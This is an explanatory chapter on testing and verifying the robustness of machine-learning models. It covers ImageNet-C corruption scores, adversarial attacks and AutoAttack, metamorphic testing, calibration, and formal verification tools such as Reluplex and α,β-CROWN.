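The result depends a good deal on the second and fourth steps. The same model might have passed with σ at 0.05, and it would have passed with a different score. Rabanser and colleagues score an agent's robustness as the share of its normal accuracy that it keeps. The sign classifier labelled 960 originals and 880 noisy copies correctly, so it keeps 91.7% of its normal accuracy. It would meet a requirement to keep 90% of its normal accuracy, even though it misses a requirement to reach 90% accuracy on the noisy copies. A company that picks its score after seeing the results can often find one that its model passes.

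A change can also be too severe to be informative. If people can't see the object in an image, we learn little from a model's failure to recognise it. *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out the highest of five severity levels in a popular image test because the damage often hides the object.

Testers usually apply one change at a time. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025) tests 19 kinds of image change separately, so that the cause of a failure is easier to identify. But real conditions often occur together, and a model that copes with fog and darkness separately may still fail in fog at night. The paper's test also favours pictures on which models' answers varied as the damage increased. This helps reveal differences between models, but failure rates on these pictures will overstate how often models fail on ordinary ones.

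### Natural changes and ImageNet-C

The best-known test of natural changes is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built from the ImageNet test photographs. They wrote programs for 15 kinds of damage, which they call corruptions:

| Group | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise |
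| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Each of the 15 corruptions has five levels of severity, so every photograph has 75 damaged versions. Developers may train their models on other altered images, but Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on these corruptions, because the test is meant to show how a model handles changes it was not trained on.

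Some corruptions make recognition much harder than others, so a plain average of the error rates would mostly reflect the hardest ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore compare each model with AlexNet, the classifier from 2012. For each corruption they compute a corruption error (CE):

CE = 100 × (sum of the model's error rates at severities 1 to 5) / (sum of AlexNet's error rates at severities 1 to 5)

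Suppose a model's error rates in fog are 20%, 25%, 30%, 40% and 50%, which add up to 165, and AlexNet's are 50%, 55%, 60%, 65% and 70%, which add up to 300. The model's corruption error for fog is then 100 × 165/300 = 55, meaning it makes 55% as many errors as AlexNet.

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is a model's average corruption error over all 15 corruptions. ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, has a published mCE of 76.7, with individual values ranging from 57 for brightness to 89 for frosted glass.

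A model can have a low mCE because it is accurate on everything. To isolate the effect of the corruption, Hendrycks and Dietterich also calculate a relative corruption error, which subtracts each model's error rate on clean photographs before dividing. If the model in the example has a clean error rate of 10%, fog adds 10, 15, 20, 30 and 40 points, or 115 in total. AlexNet's clean error rate is 43.5%, and fog adds a total of 82.5 points to it. The model's relative corruption error is therefore 100 × 115/82.5, or about 139. Fog raises its error rate more than AlexNet's, even though it still makes far fewer errors in fog than AlexNet does.

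ResNet-50 made about half as many errors as AlexNet on clean photographs, but its relative mCE was 105.0, slightly worse than AlexNet's 100. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness to corruption had barely changed between the two. Some larger models did better, including ResNeXt-101, which scored 80.1.

#### What current models score

Scores have since improved a lot. *DINOv3* (2025) introduces an image model from Meta and compares it with other leading models. The researchers added a simple classifier to each model and trained only the classifier on ImageNet. The last column apparently gives the mean corruption error, where lower is better.

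| Model | Accuracy on clean ImageNet photographs | Score on ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 88.4% | 19.6 |
| PEcore | 89.3% | 22.7 |
| DINOv2 | 87.3% | 24.1 |
| SigLIP 2 | 89.1% | 30.0 |
| EVA-CLIP | 87.9% | 33.0 |

SigLIP 2 is slightly more accurate than DINOv3 on clean photographs, but its score on damaged photographs is about 50% worse. A buyer who expects poor images could not learn this from the clean score. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a similar finding for models that answer questions about images. Their accuracy and robustness were only weakly correlated in a test with 14 corruptions.

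These low scores don't prove that the models can handle unfamiliar damage. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that current models learn from huge collections of internet pictures, which already include blurred, noisy and heavily compressed images. The damage in ImageNet-C was new to models trained only on clean photographs, but it isn't new to current models. Training on blurred images is still useful if customers will send blurred pictures. A good score is therefore reasonable evidence about those 15 kinds of damage, but much weaker evidence about anything else.

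ImageNet-C can also make a model look worse than it would be in use. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) quotes researchers who object that the test treats every damaged image as the model's first encounter with that kind of damage, even if the model has already processed many images with the same damage. A camera with a dirty lens produces thousands of pictures with the same smear, and a system that adjusts to the smear could do much better in use than on the test.

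### Worst-case changes

Unlike natural changes such as fog, an attacker's changes are meant to fool the classifier. A test of worst-case changes therefore needs a threat model, which Owotogbe and colleagues define as the assumptions about what an attacker can know and do. In the usual threat model, the attacker knows everything about the classifier and may alter the image by at most a fixed amount, written ε (epsilon).

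The most common measure of size, ℓ∞ ("L-infinity"), is the largest change to any single colour value in the image. With ε = 8/255, the attacker may make each value up to 8 steps lighter or darker on a 255-step scale, which people can hardly see. By comparison, Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 typically changes each value by about 25 steps.

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model labels correctly under every allowed change:

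robust accuracy = (images labelled correctly under every change of size ε or less) / (all test images)

Nobody can try every change, so testers run a program, called an attack, that searches for one that causes an error. They count an image as robust if the attack finds nothing. But a failed search doesn't prove that no such change exists, so a weak attack makes a model look more robust than it is. Suppose a model labels 960 of 1,000 clean photographs correctly, but some allowed change would make it mislabel 500 of those. Its true robust accuracy is 46%, but an attack that finds such changes for only 200 of the 500 would put it at 76%.

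#### How an attack works, and how it fails

The standard attack, projected gradient descent or PGD, starts from the original image. It calculates, for each colour value, whether making it lighter or darker would increase the model's loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's answer is. It moves every value a small step in the harmful direction, trims any change larger than ε, and repeats. In symbols, one round is

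x ← P(x + η × sign(∇L))

where x is the current image, ∇L (the gradient) gives the direction in which the loss rises, η is the step size, and P trims the result back to the allowed range.

PGD can fail for reasons unrelated to a model's robustness. The step size may be badly chosen, or the model may be so confident that the computer rounds the gradient to zero, leaving the attack with no direction to follow. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, describe a model with the second problem. Its accuracy was 81.30% on clean images and 79.67% under an improved form of PGD that used the ordinary loss, so it seemed almost immune, but stronger attacks cut its accuracy to 40.22%. Dividing the model's internal scores by a constant would have restored the gradient without changing any of its labels.

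Testers can look for this problem directly. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that an automatic check detected it in 11 of 12 setups known to have it.

#### What AutoAttack standardised

Before 2020, researchers who proposed a defence usually chose and tuned the attack that tested it. They had little reason to tune it well, and even careful ones could miss a weakness. Croce and Hein's solution, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with fixed settings:

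- a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size
- the same method with a different loss, which does not go flat when a model is overconfident
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the label
- Square Attack, which tries random changes and uses only the model's output scores, so a missing gradient can't stop it

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. Using several attacks matters because a model can resist one completely and still be vulnerable to others. For one model that Croce and Hein tested, FAB failed on every image, but Square Attack reduced the model's accuracy to 20.44%, and the four attacks together reduced it to 18.50%. The model's developers had reported 52.4%.

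Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models whose outputs involved no randomness. Accuracy under attack was lower than the developers had reported for all but one model, and more than 10 percentage points lower for 13. One model that recognised handwritten digits fell from a reported 64.25% to zero. The models came from papers at leading conferences, so expert review had not caught the overestimates.

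A weak attack can also distort comparisons between models. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) gives results for ImageNet classifiers with ε = 4/255. One classifier led another by 2.4 points under 100 steps of PGD, but that lead disappeared under AutoAttack, a stronger attack, where it trailed by 0.7 points. With only 1,000 test images, a difference of 0.7 points is too small to show which classifier is more robust.

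Croce and Hein describe AutoAttack as a minimum test. An adaptive attack, designed against a particular model's defence, may reveal failures that a standard program misses. Only a mathematical proof can show that no change within the bound will make the model fail.

#### What the rankings show now

RobustBench ranks image classifiers by robust accuracy, using AutoAttack as the standard test. Its main list uses CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, with ε = 8/255. In April 2026 the top model had 93.68% accuracy on clean images and 73.71% robust accuracy. RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, an early copy of the ranking from 2020, lists an ordinary classifier with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy. Training for robustness clearly works, but progress since 2020 has been modest, as the best model then already had 65.87% robust accuracy.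 The current leader also needed 300 million extra synthetic training images.

The second model on the list shows why AutoAttack is only a minimum test. Its robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 75.28%, which would have put it first, but an attack adapted to its defence reduced this to 73.10%. *RobustBench*, the paper that introduced the ranking, invites outsiders to submit adaptive attacks so that developers don't simply tune their defences to AutoAttack.

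The ranking is also getting old. According to *VanillaBench* (2026), the newest of the 98 models on the main list date from 2024. ImageNet's larger and more varied pictures are harder. One classifier in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* had 79.1% accuracy on clean photographs and 53.1% under AutoAttack, even though ε was half as large.

#### Are small changes realistic?

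Critics object that tiny, calculated changes have little to do with real conditions. Rain alters a picture by far more than 8 steps in 255. A vandal with spray paint also makes large changes, and usually can't control individual pixels. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite earlier researchers who wanted to change the rules of these tests to better match real attacks.

According to RobustBench's website, research on small changes has been useful for other purposes, including security, more understandable models and better performance on changes that were not part of training. A fixed limit on the size of the change also lets researchers compare models fairly, which is difficult with changes such as graffiti. And the tests can show that a model relies on something other than what people see, because its answer changes when nothing visible has changed.

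This argument is a good defence of using small changes in research, but a weaker defence of making robust accuracy a condition for release. Researchers did not choose the 8/255 limit to match what a real attacker can do. The test is most relevant when people can edit a digital image before the model receives it, such as a picture uploaded to a website that filters banned content. For a car's camera, fog, dirt and stickers deserve more testing time.

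### Tests without known answers

All of these scores depend on an oracle, a source of correct answers, which is often expensive or unavailable. A metamorphic test does not need one because it checks whether related inputs produce suitably related outputs. The idea comes from conventional software testing. A tester may not know the sine of 1.234 but does know that it must equal the sine of π − 1.234, so a program that gives different values has a fault.

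In *DeepTest*, Tian, Pei and colleagues (2018) tested driving models by adding artificial rain, fog and blur to pictures of roads and checking whether each model's steering angle stayed about the same. They didn't need to know the ideal angle, because light rain shouldn't change where the road goes. They found thousands of errors in three models that had done well in a competition for self-driving software.

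Hendrycks and Dietterich used a similar test for image classifiers. They made short sequences in which a photograph changed slightly from one frame to the next, and counted how often the model's label changed. ResNet-18, a smaller version of ResNet-50, gave a different label 15.6% of the time when they gradually resized the picture.

Metamorphic tests can miss serious faults. For example, a car that always steers straight ahead passes the rain test. The expected relationship may also be wrong, since fog can be thick enough that a driver should behave differently. These tests are best used as an easy way to find errors across a large amount of unlabelled data, alongside a smaller set of cases with known answers.

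CheckList combines both approaches for language models. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *Beyond Accuracy*. The tester lists abilities that the model should have, such as understanding negation, and writes up to three kinds of test for each:

- simple cases with a known answer
- changes that should not affect the output
- changes that should move the output in a known direction

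A model that judges whether a customer is happy should give the same answer for "The flight to Chicago was awful" and "The flight to Dallas was awful". Software can generate hundreds of such sentences by swapping in other city names. In a study by Ribeiro's team, people who used CheckList wrote twice as many tests as those who didn't, and found almost three times as many bugs. Rabanser and colleagues applied the same principle when they tested agents on reworded instructions.

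CheckList helps find specific weaknesses, but its failure rates are hard to interpret. A model that fails on 20% of the sentences from one template may fail far more or less often with real customers, who don't write from templates.

### Does testing more of the network find more faults?

Testers need a way to decide when they have run enough cases. For neural networks, one proposed substitute for the coverage targets of ordinary software is neuron coverage, which *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) introduced. A neuron is a small unit of the network that takes in numbers and outputs another number. It counts as covered if its output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input. If 900 of a network's 1,000 neurons are covered, neuron coverage is 90%.

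A high figure may mean little, because a neuron's output isn't right or wrong by itself, and the network's answer depends on how all the neurons' outputs combine.

Experiments support these doubts. In *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2019) found no strong correlation between the coverage of a set of natural images and how many of them the model got wrong. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) generated tests designed to raise coverage and found that these revealed fewer defects and looked less natural than other tests.

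A buyer currently has little reason to trust a model because its developer reports 95% neuron coverage. Researchers have proposed more complicated coverage measures, and one of them may prove useful.

### Confidence and abstaining

A model that fails on some changed inputs may still be safe to use if its confidence falls when it is likely to be wrong. Testers often measure this with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort predictions into groups, or bins, by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

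ECE = Σ (n/N) × |accuracy − average confidence|

The sum runs over the bins, n is the number of predictions in a bin, and N is the total number. Suppose the sign classifier labels ten photographs, and the tester uses two bins:

| Bin | Predictions | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence of 80% or more | 5 | 90% | 4 | 80% | 10 points |
| Confidence below 80% | 5 | 60% | 2 | 40% | 20 points |

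The expected calibration error is 5/10 × 0.10 + 5/10 × 0.20 = 0.15. On average, the model's confidence is 15 percentage points away from its accuracy, and it is too confident in both bins. A real test needs many more predictions, since one lucky guess here would change a bin's accuracy by 20 points. The result also depends on how the predictions are binned, because putting overconfident and underconfident predictions in the same bin can hide both errors.

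The simplest use of confidence is to let the model abstain, which means passing a case to a person instead of answering. If the sign classifier answers only when its confidence is at least 80%, it labels five of the ten photographs and gets four right. Its accuracy rises from 60% on all ten photographs to 80% on the five it labels, but someone has to check the other five.

The best threshold depends on what mistakes cost. If a wrong label costs £10 and a human check costs £1, the model should abstain whenever its chance of error is above 10%, so a well-calibrated model should answer only when it is at least 90% confident. The overconfident sign classifier would sometimes answer when it should abstain. If only 80% of its answers at 90% confidence are right, each costs £2 on average, rather than the £1 its confidence implies.

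A threshold chosen on clean data may not work on changed data. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues (2019) tested image classifiers on corruptions like those in ImageNet-C and found that calibration generally worsened as the corruptions became more severe. Using clean data to adjust a model's confidence did not solve the problem. Testers should therefore also measure calibration on changed inputs, at each level of severity.

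### Does robustness to one change carry over to another?

Robustness to one kind of change carries over only partly to others, mostly to similar ones, and a tester cannot count on it. Even training on one kind of blur may not help with another, according to work that Hendrycks and Dietterich cite. The robot controller ZimaBlue became worse at handling new starting positions after training that greatly improved its handling of moved cameras. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, explain that a defence against one type of small change by an attacker offers no guarantee against other types and can even make a model more vulnerable to them.

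Some methods make models more robust to changed inputs. Hendrycks and Dietterich report that training ResNet-50 on artistically restyled pictures, which discourages reliance on surface texture, lowered its mean corruption error from 76.7 to 69.3. They also found that a defence designed to stop attacks, which other researchers had already bypassed, still made a model's labels 41% less likely to flip under ordinary small changes such as noise, blur and snow.

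The most direct recent test used damage that models were unlikely to have seen. For LAION-C, Li and colleagues invented six artificial distortions, such as rebuilding a picture from tiny unrelated pictures or covering it with stickers. They simplified the task to 16 broad categories. A strong model with 99.8% accuracy on clean photographs scored as follows, averaged over five levels of severity:

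| Distortion | Before training on the distortions | After training on them |
|---|---|---|
| Stickers | 24.6% | 67.4% |
| Mosaic of small pictures | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Vertical lines | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Geometric shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Digital glitches | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Checkerboard of light and dark | 88.2% | 97.8% |

The gains from training show that the damaged pictures still contained enough information to identify many more of the objects. The results in the first column vary so widely that a tester could have inferred little about the others from any one of them.

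Li and colleagues are nevertheless optimistic, because the best models matched or beat the best of 19 human volunteers on most of the distortions. The comparison somewhat favours the models, since it takes the best of a large group of models for each distortion, and the volunteers had only 2.5 seconds to look at each picture. A company normally releases one model, which may not be the best on the distortion its customers encounter.

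Developers can test how a model handles unfamiliar changes by keeping some changes out of development. Hendrycks and Dietterich supply four extra image corruptions, such as spatter on the lens, for developers to use while improving a model, so that they can save the 15 main ones for the final test.

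## Can a model be proved to meet a requirement?

A model can be proved to meet a requirement if the model is small enough and somebody can write the requirement as mathematics. The best verification programs settle more than 90% of the problems in their field's annual competition, where most of the networks have between a few thousand and a few million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). These programs can't handle the language models behind today's chatbots, and nobody knows how to express most of what people want from a chatbot in a form that a program could check.

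Formal verification mathematically proves that a model meets a requirement for every input in a defined set, which an attack such as AutoAttack can't do.

### What goes in and what comes out

A verification program takes a network, a set of inputs, and a property that the network's output must have for every input in the set. For the sign classifier, the set might contain every version of one stop-sign photograph in which no colour value differs from the original by more than 8 steps in 255. The property would be that "stop sign" gets the highest score.

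The program normally searches for a violation, as Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues, in *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models*, explain. It can return one of three results:

- a proof that no input in the set violates the requirement
- a counterexample, which is an input that does violate it
- no answer, often because time ran out

Complete methods always reach a proof or a counterexample, given enough time. Incomplete methods are faster and can handle larger networks, but they may fail to prove a requirement that the network meets. Both kinds should be sound, meaning they never declare a requirement proved when the network doesn't meet it.

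### A small example

Most of the networks in this field use a simple function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Take a network with one input, x, and two neurons, whose output is

ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

The input x can be any number from −1 to 1, and the output must stay below 1.5. The output is the absolute value of x, so a person can see that it never exceeds 1, but a program checking thousands of neurons needs a routine method.

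One such method, bound propagation, starts with the range of the input and works out the range of each neuron in turn. Here each neuron's value lies between 0 and 1, so the output lies between 0 and 2. This is true but doesn't prove the requirement is met, because 2 is more than 1.5. The calculated range is too wide because it allows for both neurons being 1 at the same time, which can't happen.

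The program can get tighter bounds by splitting the inputs into two parts:

| Inputs | ReLU(x) | ReLU(−x) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 |
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| −1 to 0 | 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

The output stays below 1.5 in both parts, which together cover every input, so the requirement is proved. In this method, called branch and bound, the program computes bounds for each part, sets aside the parts where the bounds prove the requirement, and splits the others again. If the requirement were an output below 0.9, splitting would never prove it, but the program could find a counterexample by trying x = 1.

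Better bounds can make splitting unnecessary. When x is between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. Adding these two bounds cancels x and gives an upper bound of 1 on the sum. Linear bounds work better than plain ranges because they include how each neuron depends on the input. α,β-CROWN, the program that won the competition in 2025 and 2026, combines linear bounds with branch and bound.

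### Why the problem is hard

A ReLU is active when it passes a number on and inactive when it returns zero. Each time a program checks these two possibilities separately, it doubles the number of cases, so a network with n ReLUs can require up to 2ⁿ cases. For 300 ReLUs, that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) identifies this growth as a major obstacle to proving properties of networks.

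Good methods avoid most of these cases in practice, but probably no method can avoid them for every network. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) showed in *Reluplex* that the problem is NP-complete. Nobody has found a method that is always fast for any NP-complete problem, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

They showed this by turning a known member of the family, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT puzzle asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a whole list of conditions, such as "A or B or not C". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the expression

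1 − ReLU(C − A − B)

equals 1 when this condition is met and 0 when it isn't. A network can compute one such expression for each condition and add up the results, with some extra neurons to rule out inputs between 0 and 1. If there are 50 conditions, the output stays below 50 for every input exactly when the puzzle has no solution. A program that could quickly verify any network could therefore quickly solve any 3-SAT puzzle.

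### Reluplex and the aircraft networks

Katz and colleagues tested their program, Reluplex, on an early version of ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. The system's advice came from a table of more than 2 GB, a lot of memory for certified aircraft equipment, so its developers had tried replacing the table with 45 small networks totaling less than 3 MB. Each network has 300 ReLUs and takes five numbers, including the distance between the two aircraft and their speeds. It scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

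Earlier certification work had included 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues point out that these simulations could not rule out bad advice on inputs that nobody had simulated.

Reluplex gives every neuron a trial value, then repairs any contradictions between the values one at a time. It splits on a ReLU only after repairing it five times. It also tightens the bounds as it goes, and after it had split on about 10% of the ReLUs, the bounds often determined the rest. Earlier specialised tools could handle only 10 to 20 neurons in a single layer.

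The researchers checked ten requirements, most of them on a single network and the others on up to 45. Of the 171 checks in their results table, 130 ended in a proof, 36 in a counterexample and 5 in a timeout. For example, they proved that none of the 42 networks they checked ever gives the advice "clear of conflict" in certain situations where the other aircraft is directly ahead. Checking one requirement took about 110 hours of computing, and the check still timed out on 4 of the 45 networks.

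All but one of the counterexamples concerned a single requirement, that "clear of conflict" should never get the worst score when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. Thirty-five networks violated this requirement. The program could find the violations, but people had to decide whether they mattered. They later judged the behaviour acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice. So even for a small system with five well-understood inputs, the engineers wrote down a requirement that they didn't really need.

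Verification has become much faster since then. In 2026, three programs each settled all 186 problems in a standard set based on these networks, with a limit of about two minutes per problem. Some of this improvement comes from better hardware.

### What the annual competition shows

Researchers have compared their verification programs every year since 2020 in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, or VNN-COMP. A program earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer. Eight teams entered in 2025, and one withdrew during the evaluation, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). The problems came in 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. A benchmark was classed as extended if fewer than half of the participants had voted for it. The networks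 ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million.

α,β-CROWN settled 2,575 of the 2,699 regular problems, or 95%. This sounds more impressive than it is, because 1,080 of them came from one benchmark of sentence classifiers with only about 4,000 parameters each.

The 2026 competition was larger, with 13 programs, 24 regular benchmarks and 6 extended ones. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports that α,β-CROWN won again and settled 3,164 of 3,373 regular problems, or 94%. The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on seven benchmarks in both years. Small differences between the years mean little because the exact problems can change.

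| Benchmark | Parameters | Settled in 2025 | Settled in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 100% | 100% |
| Aircraft networks (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 100% | 100% |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 62.5% | 61.5% |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.7 million | 95.6% | 80.0% |
| Photographs in 100 categories (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| Photographs (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 87.5% | 88.5% |
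| Photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | 100% | 100% |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16 is by far the largest network, but it had only 18 problems, and some of these allowed changes to just a few pixels. The vision transformers are far smaller, but they use the same basic design as language models, which is harder to bound than a plain ReLU network. The benchmark's designers had also removed the easiest problems.

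A program can settle a problem by finding a counterexample instead of a proof. For traffic signs, α,β-CROWN found 43 counterexamples in 45 problems in 2025 and 36 in 2026, and no program proved any requirement in either year. The company with the sign classifier might also pay for verification and receive a list of failures. But these networks use an unusual step function, so other sign classifiers may be easier to verify.

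A deliberately simple program called SuperSimple settled 46% of the problems set in 2026 (1,551 of them). It searches for a counterexample, computes linear bounds and stops if neither works. A company without specialist knowledge could therefore get useful results on easy problems.

#### Wrong answers from the programs themselves

Verification programs can have bugs. Under the strict rules of 2025, SobolBox gave 55 wrong answers, NeuralSAT 5 and CORA 2. SobolBox's errors result from its design, because it samples inputs and declares a requirement met if the samples suggest it is. Its developer describes these results as "high-confidence but unsound".

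It can be hard to tell whether a proof is right. In 2025, another program, NNV, reported 190 of the 200 CIFAR-100 problems as proved and ranked first on that benchmark. When the organisers also accepted counterexamples that missed the limit by a tiny rounding error, 19 of these results counted as wrong, and NNV fell to last place.

In 2026, Agate had 955 answers marked wrong, partly because a last-minute bug spoiled its counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94 and α,β-CROWN had 1. A bad counterexample is fairly harmless, because anyone can run the network on it and see that it doesn't violate the requirement. A false proof is much worse, and the organisers can detect one only if another program finds a valid counterexample or they already know the answer.

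Some of the best results may therefore be wrong. In 2026, a program called ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer problems, while α,β-CROWN reported only 123. ACT may use a better method. But it also gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks, and the designers of the vision transformer benchmark had removed most problems with easy-to-find counterexamples, so a false proof would probably go unnoticed. Ladner and colleagues want programs eventually to produce proofs that a separate, simpler program can check, and buyers of verified models should want this too.

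#### What provable robustness costs

Developers can train a network so that it is easier to verify, but it then becomes less accurate. One of the 2026 benchmarks uses networks trained in this way on CIFAR-10, the pictures that RobustBench also uses. α,β-CROWN tried to verify each network on 10,000 pictures:

| Largest change to any colour value | Accuracy on clean pictures | Provably correct under every allowed change | Timed out |
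|---|---|---|---|
| 2 steps in 255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| 8 steps in 255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |

The top model on RobustBench has 93.7% accuracy on clean pictures and 73.7% under attack, with the same limit of 8 steps. A better attack could lower the 73.7% but not the 35.5%, as long as the proofs are right. Still, few customers would accept a classifier that gets more than 40% of clean pictures wrong, even with that guarantee.

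### Randomised smoothing

Another approach gives up some certainty in return for working on networks of any size. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) developed the standard version in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. It turns an ordinary classifier into a vote:

1. Make many copies of the picture and add different Gaussian noise, with standard deviation σ, to each.
2. Run the classifier on every copy.
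3. Answer with the most common label.

Suppose a share p of all possible noisy copies would get the winning label. No change to the original picture smaller than

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can then make a different label win. R is called the certified radius. Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the average at which a share p of a bell curve lies below. For p = 0.99 it is about 2.33, so with σ = 0.5 the radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16.

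The formula works because changing the picture only shifts the cloud of noisy copies around it. If the change is small compared with σ, the new cloud overlaps heavily with the old one, and most of the votes must stay the same. In the worst case, a change of size r reduces the winning share to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations above the average. In the example, a change of size 0.5 could reduce the share from 99% to about 91%. At 1.16 it could fall to 50%, and another label might win.

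The size of a change here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, so a radius of 1.16 allows all of them to change by about 5 steps out of 255, which is too few to cover the usual 8-step test. For a picture with 150,528 values, the input size of VGG-16, the same radius allows less than one step each.

#### How this differs from a deterministic proof

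The model can't label every possible noisy copy, so we have to estimate p, the share that get the winning label, from a sample. If 9,930 of 10,000 sampled copies get that label, we can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 99%. The certificate for that picture then has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong because of sampling error, a risk that a deterministic proof doesn't have.

The guarantee also applies only to the vote, not to the original classifier. A company that certifies the vote but releases the original classifier because it is faster has no guarantee for its product. The vote requires running the network many times for each picture, which may be too slow for a car.

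Randomized smoothing uses only the classifier's answers, so it can be applied to a network of any size or design. Cohen and colleagues reported a certified accuracy of 49% on ImageNet for changes smaller than 0.5. Adding more noise (a larger σ) can extend the radius, but it also makes the pictures harder to recognise, which lowers p and the accuracy of the vote.

### Requirements that nobody can write down

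The aircraft networks suit formal verification because their inputs have a physical meaning. An engineer can define "the other aircraft is close and directly ahead" as a range of distances and angles. Since nobody can define "a photograph of a stop sign" as a range of pixel values, researchers instead take particular photographs and prove that small changes to each do not change its label. A proof for 1,000 photographs covers an enormous number of pictures, but it doesn't apply to the next photograph that a car's camera takes. It also shows only that the label stays the same, so somebody still has to check that the original label was right.

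The sentence classifiers in VNN-COMP have a similar problem. One is supposed to recognise when a user asks a chatbot whether it is a robot. The designers reworded each sentence in several ways, used a language model to turn each version into a point defined by 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box that contained all the points. The program then tries to prove that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. But some points in the box may not correspond to any sentence, and other rewordings may fall outside it. The proof also doesn't cover the language model that produces the numbers. Even with this simplified requirement, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 662 of the 1,080 problems in 2026.

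Language models are hard to prove correct because they are so large and because their requirements are hard to define mathematically. Dolcetti and colleagues note that these models can have hundreds of billions of parameters, more than a thousand times as many as VGG-16. Faster computers and better bounds may eventually help with the size, but it is less clear what anyone would prove. "Never invents a fact" would need a complete mathematical description of which statements are true, and "never gives harmful advice" would need one of harm.

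Dolcetti and colleagues also object that researchers mostly verify models and seldom whole systems. A proof about the aircraft networks, for example, assumes that the sensors report the right distance. A developer who retrains a model also has to repeat the proof, just as they would repeat a test.

### Proofs that fail on real hardware

A proof normally treats a network's calculations as exact, but computers round numbers. With the usual 32-bit numbers, a computer that adds 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracts 100,000,000 gets 0, because rounding removes the 1. If it subtracts first and adds the 1 last, it gets 1. Different processors add a network's terms in different orders, so the same network can give slightly different outputs on different machines.

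In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues found that some counterexamples violated the requirement on one machine but not on another. For 2026, the organisers fixed the software versions used for checking and no longer let a borderline counterexample overturn another program's proof. Ladner and colleagues admit that these changes make the results repeatable but don't settle which answer is right.

Rounding can also affect the verification program's own calculations. Reluplex used ordinary rounded arithmetic because exact arithmetic is usually at least ten times slower. Katz and colleagues monitored the accumulated error but acknowledged that this didn't guarantee soundness.

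An attacker may be able to exploit rounding errors that a proof ignores. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) found inputs just inside the limits of a proof that the network got wrong, even though a complete verification program had declared it robust there. Developers can guard against this by leaving a margin. If rounding can change each output by at most 0.001, they can prove that the right label's score is more than 0.002 above every other label's score. Some programs, including PyRAT when it runs on an ordinary processor, allow for rounding in their bounds.

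### The dispute over guaranteed-safe AI

Some researchers want to extend proof to much more powerful AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), proposes three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The proof may give an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out. Clark Barrett, who worked on Reluplex, co-wrote the paper with the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, among others.

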